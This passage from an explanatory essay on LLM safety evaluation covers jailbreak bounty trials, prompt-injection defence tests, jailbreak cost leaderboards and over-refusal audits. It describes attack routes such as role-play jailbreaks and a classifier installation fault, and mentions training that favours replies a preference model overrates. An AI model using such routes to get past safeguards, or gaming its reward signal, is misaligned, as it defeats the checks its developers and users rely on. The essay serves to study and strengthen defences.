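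The choice of standard makes little difference to most of the 2025 results, because the defences failed after few attempts. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed between 14 and 46 attempts, depending on the defence. A real attacker might not get that many chances to plant text in a victim's inbox, but could practise on another copy of the same product. The replay experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that attacks developed this way would often work again.

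The attacker's budget matters much more for defences that survive a modest attack. An unlimited budget is a good standard for testing a claim that an attack is impossible, but few language-model defences can support such a claim. For the rest, reporting how attack success grows with effort is more informative. Some later safeguard tests do this by estimating how much an attack would cost.

### A limit outside the model

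Some designs can support a stronger claim because they do not rely on the model to recognise an attack. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, described a system in which ordinary program code decides what an assistant may do. The code gives each input a trust level according to where it came from, with the operator's instructions at the top, then the user's request, then documents, then web pages. If $r(x_i)$ is the trust level of input $x_i$, anything derived from several inputs receives the lowest level among them:

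$$r(\text{result})=\min_i\, r(x_i)$$

The code permits an action only if the inputs controlling it have a high enough trust level. A web page can contain any instruction and may mislead the model, but it cannot authorise an email. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found no way for an untrusted input to authorise an action. Because combining inputs can never raise the trust level, the proof extends to chains of any length.

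Shkolnikov then tested the system with adaptive attackers, including one with full knowledge of the defence. None of their 12 attempts to trigger a forbidden action succeeded, but 12 attempts are too few to rule out an attack success rate as high as about 22%, so the guarantee depends on the proof. The system's protection against misleading text, which had no proof, stopped 87% of adaptive attacks and 94% of static ones. With only 30 adaptive cases, that difference could be due to chance.

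The proof assumes that the code works as designed and that the operator has labelled the inputs correctly. Nasr and colleagues had left out a related group of defences, which plan an assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They noted that such designs suit only some tasks. An assistant cannot plan all its actions in advance if the next step depends on what an email says.

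Other researchers want more testing before anyone relies on these systems. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that nobody has yet tested defences outside the model against a standard set of independent adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* found injections that beat some of these defences, particularly those that still rely on a language model for part of the decision. Limits on actions also do little about jailbreaks, where the text itself is harmful and the user is the one asking for it.

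## Safeguards measured by what it costs to break them, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several groups reported how much time, money or computation it took to break a model's safeguards. Redwood Research had timed attacks on its injury filter in 2022, but the newer tests covered leading commercial models and requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. These results are closer than refusal rates to what a security engineer would measure, but they depend heavily on what the testers counted as a break and which attacks they allowed.

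### Paying people to find a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a safeguard that Anthropic placed around its Claude models. One classifier reads the user's message and another reads the answer as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list permits questions about common household chemicals, for example, but forbids questions about buying or purifying restricted ones.

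Anthropic mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Its researchers reasoned that an untrained person making a weapon would need correct help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that worked on only one question would leave that person stuck at the next step.

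To test the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards gave. Anthropic told the participants how the defence was designed, and for most of the trial it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. They could therefore adapt their attacks much more fully than the crowdworkers who tested Anthropic's assistant in 2022.

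The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

Willison, who had written about early attacks on ChatGPT, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for an attacker who has most of the necessary expertise and lacks one or two steps. Partial success is much less useful to a beginner. Sharma and colleagues sketched a many-step process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps require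 such answers, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker has no other source of information.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a fault in the installation, which let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, and they did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair if the test is meant to measure only the classifiers. But the installation fault would have been just as useful to an attacker, and the researchers concluded that testers need to attack the whole system.

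The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. The researchers then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a collection of automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But this was a static test, so Anthropic had less evidence of how the practical version would hold up against adaptive attacks than it had for the prototype.

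In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

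The difference between the two trials' results could be due to chance. If successes arrive at random, the $3/n$ rule implies that finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours. One success in 3,700 hours is well below that rate. The public trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because a program immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. A real attacker would have to judge the answers by trying to follow them, but could keep working for longer than a week.

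### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported further attacks on the older design, some of which worked because the output classifier was not given the user's question. In the new design, a classifier evaluates the answer together with the question. To save computation, a very lightweight detector first checks the guarded model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

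Anthropic ran paid trials of four versions, with rewards that eventually rose to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack messages | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
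| One classifier that reads question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal detector, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system would refuse about 500 of every million customer requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues had reported.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust they tested, with the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per message. But at the oldest system's rate, 198,000 messages would have produced only 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between trials. The results are good evidence that Anthropic made its safeguard much cheaper without obviously weakening it,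 but weaker evidence that the final version is harder to break than the others.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

A successful attack can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older classifiers using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attack success rate that records only whether the model complied does not measure this loss. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find others that harmed the answers less.

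### A price for each model

Anthropic's trials could not show how its models compared with those of other companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested flagship models from four companies with the same attacks in June and July 2026. They did the work for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks.

The researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. The full test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first screened each attack on small samples and dropped those that did badly. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one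 domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, adds that a universal jailbreak for Grok's weakest domain, cyber, cost only $24 to find. It also says the $58 attack on Grok works in every domain tested, which overstates the result. The $58 figure is for an attack that works in at least one domain, and not even the expert-designed attacks included a universal one for Grok 4.5 in biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had been vulnerable to ten universal attacks in biology. Grok's developer had evidently improved its biological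 safeguards, while the model was as weak as before or weaker in the other domains.

An automated judge scored the answers. Timm and colleagues compared its scores with human labels on 600 examples and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

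### What "none found" can support

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random test alone could not rule out nearly that many working attacks. The $14,000 figure is likewise a statistical estimate of the least that someone searching at random with FAR.AI's toolkit would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

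The 500 expert-designed attacks are better evidence. They were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok and about 26 times as often against Gemini, but none was universal against Claude or GPT. However, the expert did not tailor them to any particular model, and the researchers excluded all methods that revise an attack based on the target's answers. Timm and colleagues wrote that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore strong evidence that Claude and GPT resisted common attacks better than Grok and Gemini did, but it gives little idea of how much a skilled attacker would have to spend to break Claude or GPT.

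In a paid trial of Anthropic's third system, participants sent 569,000 messages without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reported breaking every system tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Such an increase is useful even if every system can be broken, because it gives the company more time to notice the attempts and may discourage less committed attackers.

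All these prices are for finding an attack, and reusing a published one costs almost nothing until the company blocks it. The prices apply only to the versions FAR.AI tested in June and July 2026, and FAR.AI planned to add new models as companies released them.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry group that develops shared benchmarks, took a cheaper approach that stays closer to ordinary machine-learning tests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, defined a model's Resilience Gap as

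$$\text{Resilience Gap}=S_{\text{ordinary}}-S_{\text{attack}}$$

where $S_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the share of safe answers to plainly worded prompts, and $S_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of safe answers when a program has rewritten the same prompts as jailbreaks. For text models, MLCommons uses 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm, and the same automated judge scores both sets of answers.

All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than on the ordinary prompts. This shows that ordinary safety scores overstate how safely a model will behave under attack. A better attacker could presumably have widened the gap, since the attacks were public and fixed. The results do not help a customer choose a product, because the October 2025 version was a draft that covered only openly available models and did not name them.

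The gap between a model's scores on ordinary and attack prompts can also mislead on its own. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 99% of ordinary prompts and 90% of attack prompts, while another scores 70% and 68%. The second has the smaller gap, at 2 points against 9, but is far less safe under attack. MLCommons reports both scores along with the gap, so a careful reader can avoid this mistake.

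The score under attack is also an average over kinds of attack, so a model can score well even if it always fails against one kind. The gap is better suited to checking, each time a company updates a model, whether known attacks have started to work again. Goel and colleagues had this kind of use in mind and suggested that companies set a maximum acceptable gap for each type of harm before a release.

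### Risk against computation

A success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't account for differences in cost between attacks. Suppose one attack costs $1 per attempt and works 10% of the time, while another costs $50 per attempt and works 60% of the time. An attacker with $50 can try the expensive attack once or the cheap one 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the cheap attack has a $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%, chance of succeeding at least once.

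Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed plotting success against the computation an attacker has used. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests for which an attack has succeeded within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation used by then. One summary of the curve is the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate:

$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

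The researchers ran three kinds of attack on ten small open models. The table compares one of them, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. It gives the success rate after ten steps and, in brackets, how many trillion operations were needed to reach 50%.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's gradients | 36% (did not reach 50%) | 67% (189) |
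| Rewriting by a second language model | 98% (31.3) | 75% (44.8) |
| Ready-made templates | 86% (21.2) | 83% (24.5) |

The extra training helped most against rewriting, but it made the gradient search more successful. An average over the three attacks would hide these differences. An attacker who can choose freely would care most about the cheapest attack, ready-made templates, and the cost of that attack rose by only about 16%.

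Computation is an imperfect measure of effort, because it leaves out people's time and the risk that a company will suspend the attacker's account. It also rises with the size of the model under attack, even if the model is no better at resisting. The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the half-billion-parameter version. The larger version has 14 times as many parameters, and the researchers' formula makes the computation for each step roughly proportional to that number. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from the extra computation needed to run a larger model.

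### Estimating risk over many attempts

A tester who can make only 100 attempts per request may want to know how often an attack would succeed with 1,000. The average success rate per attempt is not enough to work this out. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 1% of attempts. The first has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the request, so after 100 attempts per request it will have succeeded on about 63% of requests. The second always works on one request in 100 and never on the others, so it will still have succeeded on only 1%.

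Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, took this variation into account. They assumed that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, and estimated its shape from a modest number of attempts. If $\text{ASR}_n$ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within $n$ attempts, their main forecast for a larger number $N$ is

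$$\text{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how many requests have a very small chance of success. A higher $\alpha$ means that extra attempts help more, although one passage in the paper has this the wrong way round. For example, if an attack has succeeded on 80% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast is 90% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests still holding out.

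Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to forecast the result of 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that assumes a request with no successes so far will never succeed. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A company that ranked threats by their success on a single attempt could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

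The formula assumes that the attacker keeps trying the same kind of attack and learns nothing from failure. Errors by the automated judge can also distort the forecast. The forecast is most useful for attackers who persist without changing their method, such as someone running a published program overnight.

### Where averages still do better

Averages are still the natural measure of excessive refusals, which affect people who are not attacking anything. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared how often each of 21 openly available models refused harmless requests with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The correlation across the models was −0.032, or almost zero. The table shows rounded results for five of the models on one benchmark, starting with the model that gave the fewest unsafe answers.

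| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model and still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen did well on both measures. A model's refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of whether it is safe or dangerous. With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, so the audit does not rule out a moderate relationship.

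Developers still face the trade-off within a single system, even though the correlation across models is near zero. If Anthropic makes one of its classifiers stricter without improving it, the classifier will block more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The comparison across models suggests that better training can improve both figures, as Anthropic did between its 2025 prototype and the 2026 system. The audit used fixed harmful prompts and took one answer to each, so Qwen's 0.2% is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

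Averages also help measure everyday harms, especially when testers break the scores down by the group affected. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and an earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. People searching for a weapons jailbreak would have no reason to test for either problem.

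Fixed tests also make it easier to choose between designs. Anthropic's trial of its final system took more than 1,700 hours and found only one high-risk vulnerability, too few to compare small changes to a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues made those comparisons with about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, and used new human attackers to test the complete systems. They warned that relying only on fixed tests could lead developers to fit safeguards too closely to those tests.

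Google's researchers made similar choices in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They developed detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks, which often resemble legitimate security work. They set each detector's threshold to minimise a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The best detectors performed about as well as a full language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google used the findings to deploy detectors in its products. The researchers also reported that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

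## Why average scores came first

OpenAI and Anthropic judged their first assistants mainly by average scores, years after research on image classifiers had shown how misleading an average can be. The companies' papers give some of the reasons. Other reasons are inferred from what the researchers did, and the cases support some of these inferences better than others.

### The habit of shared test sets

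Ranking systems by their average score on a shared test came largely from the US military. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded AI from the 1960s with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and in the 1980s some gauged progress partly by how nervous a researcher looked when presenting it. By the end of that decade AI had failed to deliver much of what its promoters had promised, and funding collapsed.

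In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a contest for speech recognition. The field had such a poor reputation that a Bell Labs executive had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Researchers would build programs for the same task, and DARPA would fund whichever transcribed the most words correctly from a recording that none of them had used. Everyone had to share their methods. Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, and a statistical model narrowly beat a program that used hand-written rules. The statistical approach won easily the next year, when five more teams took part. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, give more of the credit for the idea to Wayne and to Fred Jelinek of IBM.

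Word accuracy is a crude measure, since it counts a mistake about "not" the same as one about "the". But researchers could use it to settle arguments that years of debate had not, and it gave them quick feedback. They had been getting new results about twice a year, according to Raji and colleagues, and could now test their ideas every hour. The linguist Mark Liberman found that error rates in such contests typically fell by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. An average is useful for tracking this progress because each small improvement changes it. If a team fixes 99 of a system's 100 faults, the average improves greatly, while a worst-case score may not change.

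Freiesleben and Zezulka write that DARPA had enough money and authority to make these contests the norm, and that other fields soon copied them. Koch and Peterson recount that record scores eventually became almost a requirement for publication at the leading machine-learning conferences. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, quotes Koch and Peterson's conclusion that this makes small improvements to proven methods the safest choice for a researcher.

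Raji and colleagues objected to the way researchers later used such tests. The first contests had measured narrow, practical tasks, but people came to treat some later benchmarks as measures of general ability. GLUE, a collection of language tests, came to be used as a measure of language understanding as a whole, although its makers had picked the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues and rejected some for reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues also quoted the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is edible may need 99% or more. They recommended keeping benchmarks narrow and studying broader behaviour with other methods, including audits and adversarial tests. Harmlessness in chatbots, which they were not writing about, is as broad a goal as language understanding, and no fixed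 list of prompts could cover it.

Statisticians advise restricting access to test sets, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to reuse. Benchmarks still had an impressive record. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Researchers who tested assistants in 2022 were using a method that had helped produce the models they were testing.

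Researchers may have reused existing tests and reported the mean out of habit, even when a harsher measure was available. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported mean scores on RealToxicityPrompts, although it was designed around the worst of 25 continuations. Bai and colleagues also ran Anthropic's assistants on seven standard tests of language, knowledge and programming, because people often asked whether safety training made a model less capable. They found that it didn't make large models less capable, and argued that developers therefore had little reason to release a model without it. Average scores suited this argument because it was about typical performance.

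None of the papers gives habit as a reason, so this explanation is an inference. It also leaves much unexplained, because some researchers with the same machine learning background did look for attacks. Facebook researchers paid people to beat a filter in 2019, and DeepMind researchers trained one model to attack another. Habit seems to have influenced how researchers combined their results more than whether they looked for attacks. For example, Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 people to attack Anthropic's assistants and then averaged the outcomes.

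### Cooperative customers

In early 2022, OpenAI tested InstructGPT on its customers' prompts and, during training, told labelers to put helpfulness first. These choices fit a company that expects people to want useful answers, and such a company has little reason to search for the worst answer a hostile user could get.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had hostile users in mind and still reported mostly averages. They had crowdworkers play malicious users, for example by seeking help with planning a bank robbery. They designed the conversations to get worse because they wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, though they thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. In 2023, Meta and OpenAI also wrote prompts designed to provoke Llama 2 and GPT-4, and published the results as percentages.

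### Offensive text and rarer harms

Most early safety tests checked for toxic or biased text, a harm that averages measure well. In Ganguli and colleagues' sample of 1,000 attacks, four of the five most common kinds concerned discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying. Terrorism and organised crime were among the less common kinds. The researchers drew their categories partly from internet companies' content moderation guidelines.

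If the kind of harm determined how companies measured safety, they should have moved towards worst-case tests as they became more worried about weapons and cyberattacks. The timing of early worst-case tests fits this explanation. Redwood Research, which was concerned about catastrophes, measured how long it took to find a failure as early as 2022, and Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks once it was guarding against chemical and biological weapons. GPT-4 is an exception, because OpenAI hired experts on such weapons to attack the model but published no success rate for their attacks.

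Even in 2022, averages were a poor measure of some of the harms researchers found. Revealing a person's real social security number, for example, would harm that person even if the model rarely did it. Ganguli and colleagues identified a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information, such as addresses and social security numbers. The assistant had made up some of the addresses, but the researchers could not easily check the social security numbers, so they filtered out possible personal information before releasing the data.

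### Attacks that looked like gibberish

Ganguli and colleagues set aside attacks learned by programs because these often seem "arbitrary and unintelligible to humans". They did not reject adversarial testing in general, and said that earlier efforts to fool language classifiers had heavily inspired their own work.

An unintelligible attack can still be dangerous, since anyone can copy and paste it. But later results from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues suggest that the automated text attacks available in 2022 were probably too weak to reveal much, so a developer who ran them could easily have gained false confidence.

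These programs were weak, which helps explain why the early papers on assistants did not use gradient-based attacks. It does not explain why the papers lacked a worst-case measure, because people could already attack chatbots in plain English. Anthropic's staff had found the role-play weakness without any program, and ChatGPT's users soon found it too.

### Money and definitions

Ganguli and colleagues described manual red teaming as expensive and possibly slow at scale. But the wages were modest for a company that trained its own large models. At the rates Anthropic paid most of its workers for each set of five attacks, 38,961 attacks would have cost between about $58,000 and $74,000. The company later paid $95,000 in rewards in one trial of its classifiers. The 2022 estimate leaves out staff time, and experts in chemistry or computer security would have charged far more.

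The difficulty of defining failure was probably a bigger obstacle to worst-case testing. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret it for themselves. A worker who compares two replies only has to say which is worse, so researchers can rank models from thousands of such choices without deciding which replies count as failures. They do have to decide that in a worst-case test, to judge whether an attack succeeded.

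Worst-case tests generally appeared first where a successful attack was easiest to define. Testers had a fairly clear idea of success when they were looking for descriptions of injuries in Redwood's work, forbidden emails in prompt-injection tests, or answers to ten set questions in Anthropic's 2025 trial. DeepMind's Sparrow suggests that clear definitions were not enough, since it had 23 written rules and its researchers still summarised the results as an average violation rate of 8%.

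The published record may also exaggerate how much companies relied on averages. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations that red team their systems have strong incentives not to share what they find, because the data are offensive and may reveal embarrassing details. The researchers also had no shared standards, and they listed "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?" among the questions the field still had to answer together.

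### One step at a time

Bai and colleagues gave the most direct explanation. They called an earlier Anthropic paper "step zero" and their own "step one", and left the worst case for later work. They first wanted a simple set of techniques that worked on current models and that later researchers could compare new ideas with. They were also wary of fixing failures one by one, because they thought this would probably treat only visible symptoms and create a false sense of security.

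Researchers who measure averages first should move on to worst-case attacks reasonably soon. Bai and colleagues announced Anthropic's red-teaming paper in a footnote, and the company published it later in 2022. But the main comparisons in that paper were still averages, and Anthropic did not publish its first large test for universal jailbreaks until 2025. Redwood was already working on worst-case reliability in 2022, so researchers did not have to finish with averages first.

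OpenAI's researchers also proposed a search for InstructGPT's worst behaviour as future work, when the model was already the default for customers. Leaving the hardest question for later is normal in a research paper, but it is harder to defend when people are already using the product.

These explanations overlap, and the cases are too few and too closely connected to separate them clearly. Ethan Perez, who led DeepMind's work on automated attacks, also co-wrote Anthropic's red-teaming paper, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Still, the plan to work in steps has the best support, because the researchers wrote it down at the time. Habit explains why even studies with live attackers summarized their results as an average, which the plan does not. Growing concern about weapons and cyberattacks probably did most to change the practice later.

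### The security mindset

Some people who worried about advanced AI had wanted developers to think like security engineers from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. The expert says that random use may never hit a rare faulty input that an attacker could find, but adds that the presence of an adversary matters less than whether something is selecting for unusual inputs.

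Yudkowsky distinguished the security mindset from what he called ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one. To protect a file of passwords, the programmer might encrypt it and hide the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check a password but cannot be turned back into one. The system then doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

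By this standard, training a model to refuse each newly discovered jailbreak looks like ordinary paranoia. A system in which ordinary code prevents a web page from authorising an email, even if the model treats the page's instructions as legitimate, is closer to the security mindset. Nobody has a comparable solution for harmful advice, where the text itself is harmful and the developer has to rely on a model or a filter to recognise it.

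The dialogue also explains why security engineers care about apparently harmless failures. Some companies, for example, sent automated emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The role-play weakness in Anthropic's assistant was also easy to treat as minor. The offensive text that the RLHF model wrote in "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for such posts, may have done little harm, but it revealed a way round the model's training.

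Other alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that good average performance on familiar inputs is not enough, because a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage. They want developers to go beyond testing and ensure that the system never fails too badly, even in unfamiliar situations. Some also apply "worst case" to the facts about neural networks. They look for training methods that would work however unfavourable those facts turn out to be, because many proposed ways to prevent deception depend on details of what networks learn. A developer could accept the first demand without the second. In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research set out several reasons that people have for assuming the worst.

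Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor analogy for machine learning. His objection is strongest where nobody is searching for flaws. An engineer who always assumes an expert attacker will put a lot of work into preventing failures that would never have happened, and may reject methods that work well enough.

Even where attackers exist, businesses often settle for less than their security experts want. A commenter on the dialogue's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, had worked for a consulting company and seen how poor fraud prevention could be at large, successful firms. The commenter suggested that this might be reasonable, because fraud accounts for only a small share of such firms' spending and is unlikely to increase a hundredfold. Relying on average losses is sound as long as they stay fairly steady, but losses from jailbreaks may not, because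 one person can publish a method that thousands of others copy.

### Attackers and models that fail by themselves

The dispute over whether to assume an adversary is easy to settle for jailbreaks, because people have been attacking chatbots since the week ChatGPT came out. It is harder to settle when a model misbehaves without anyone trying to make it. If such failures are accidents, a large enough sample of realistic use will show roughly how often they happen, and an average is a reasonable summary unless a single failure would be disastrous.

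But training can also select for failures without a human attacker. In Bai and colleagues' longer training runs, RLHF came to favour replies that the preference model overrated. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that selection matters more than the presence of an adversary. It is only weak evidence for the much stronger assumption that a model would deliberately look for ways to cause harm.

A company worried about hostile users can learn a lot by paying people to attack its model. But these attacks may reveal little about a model that misbehaves only when it appears to be in real use, or too rarely for testers to notice. To find those failures, the company also has to ask what its training could have rewarded by mistake.
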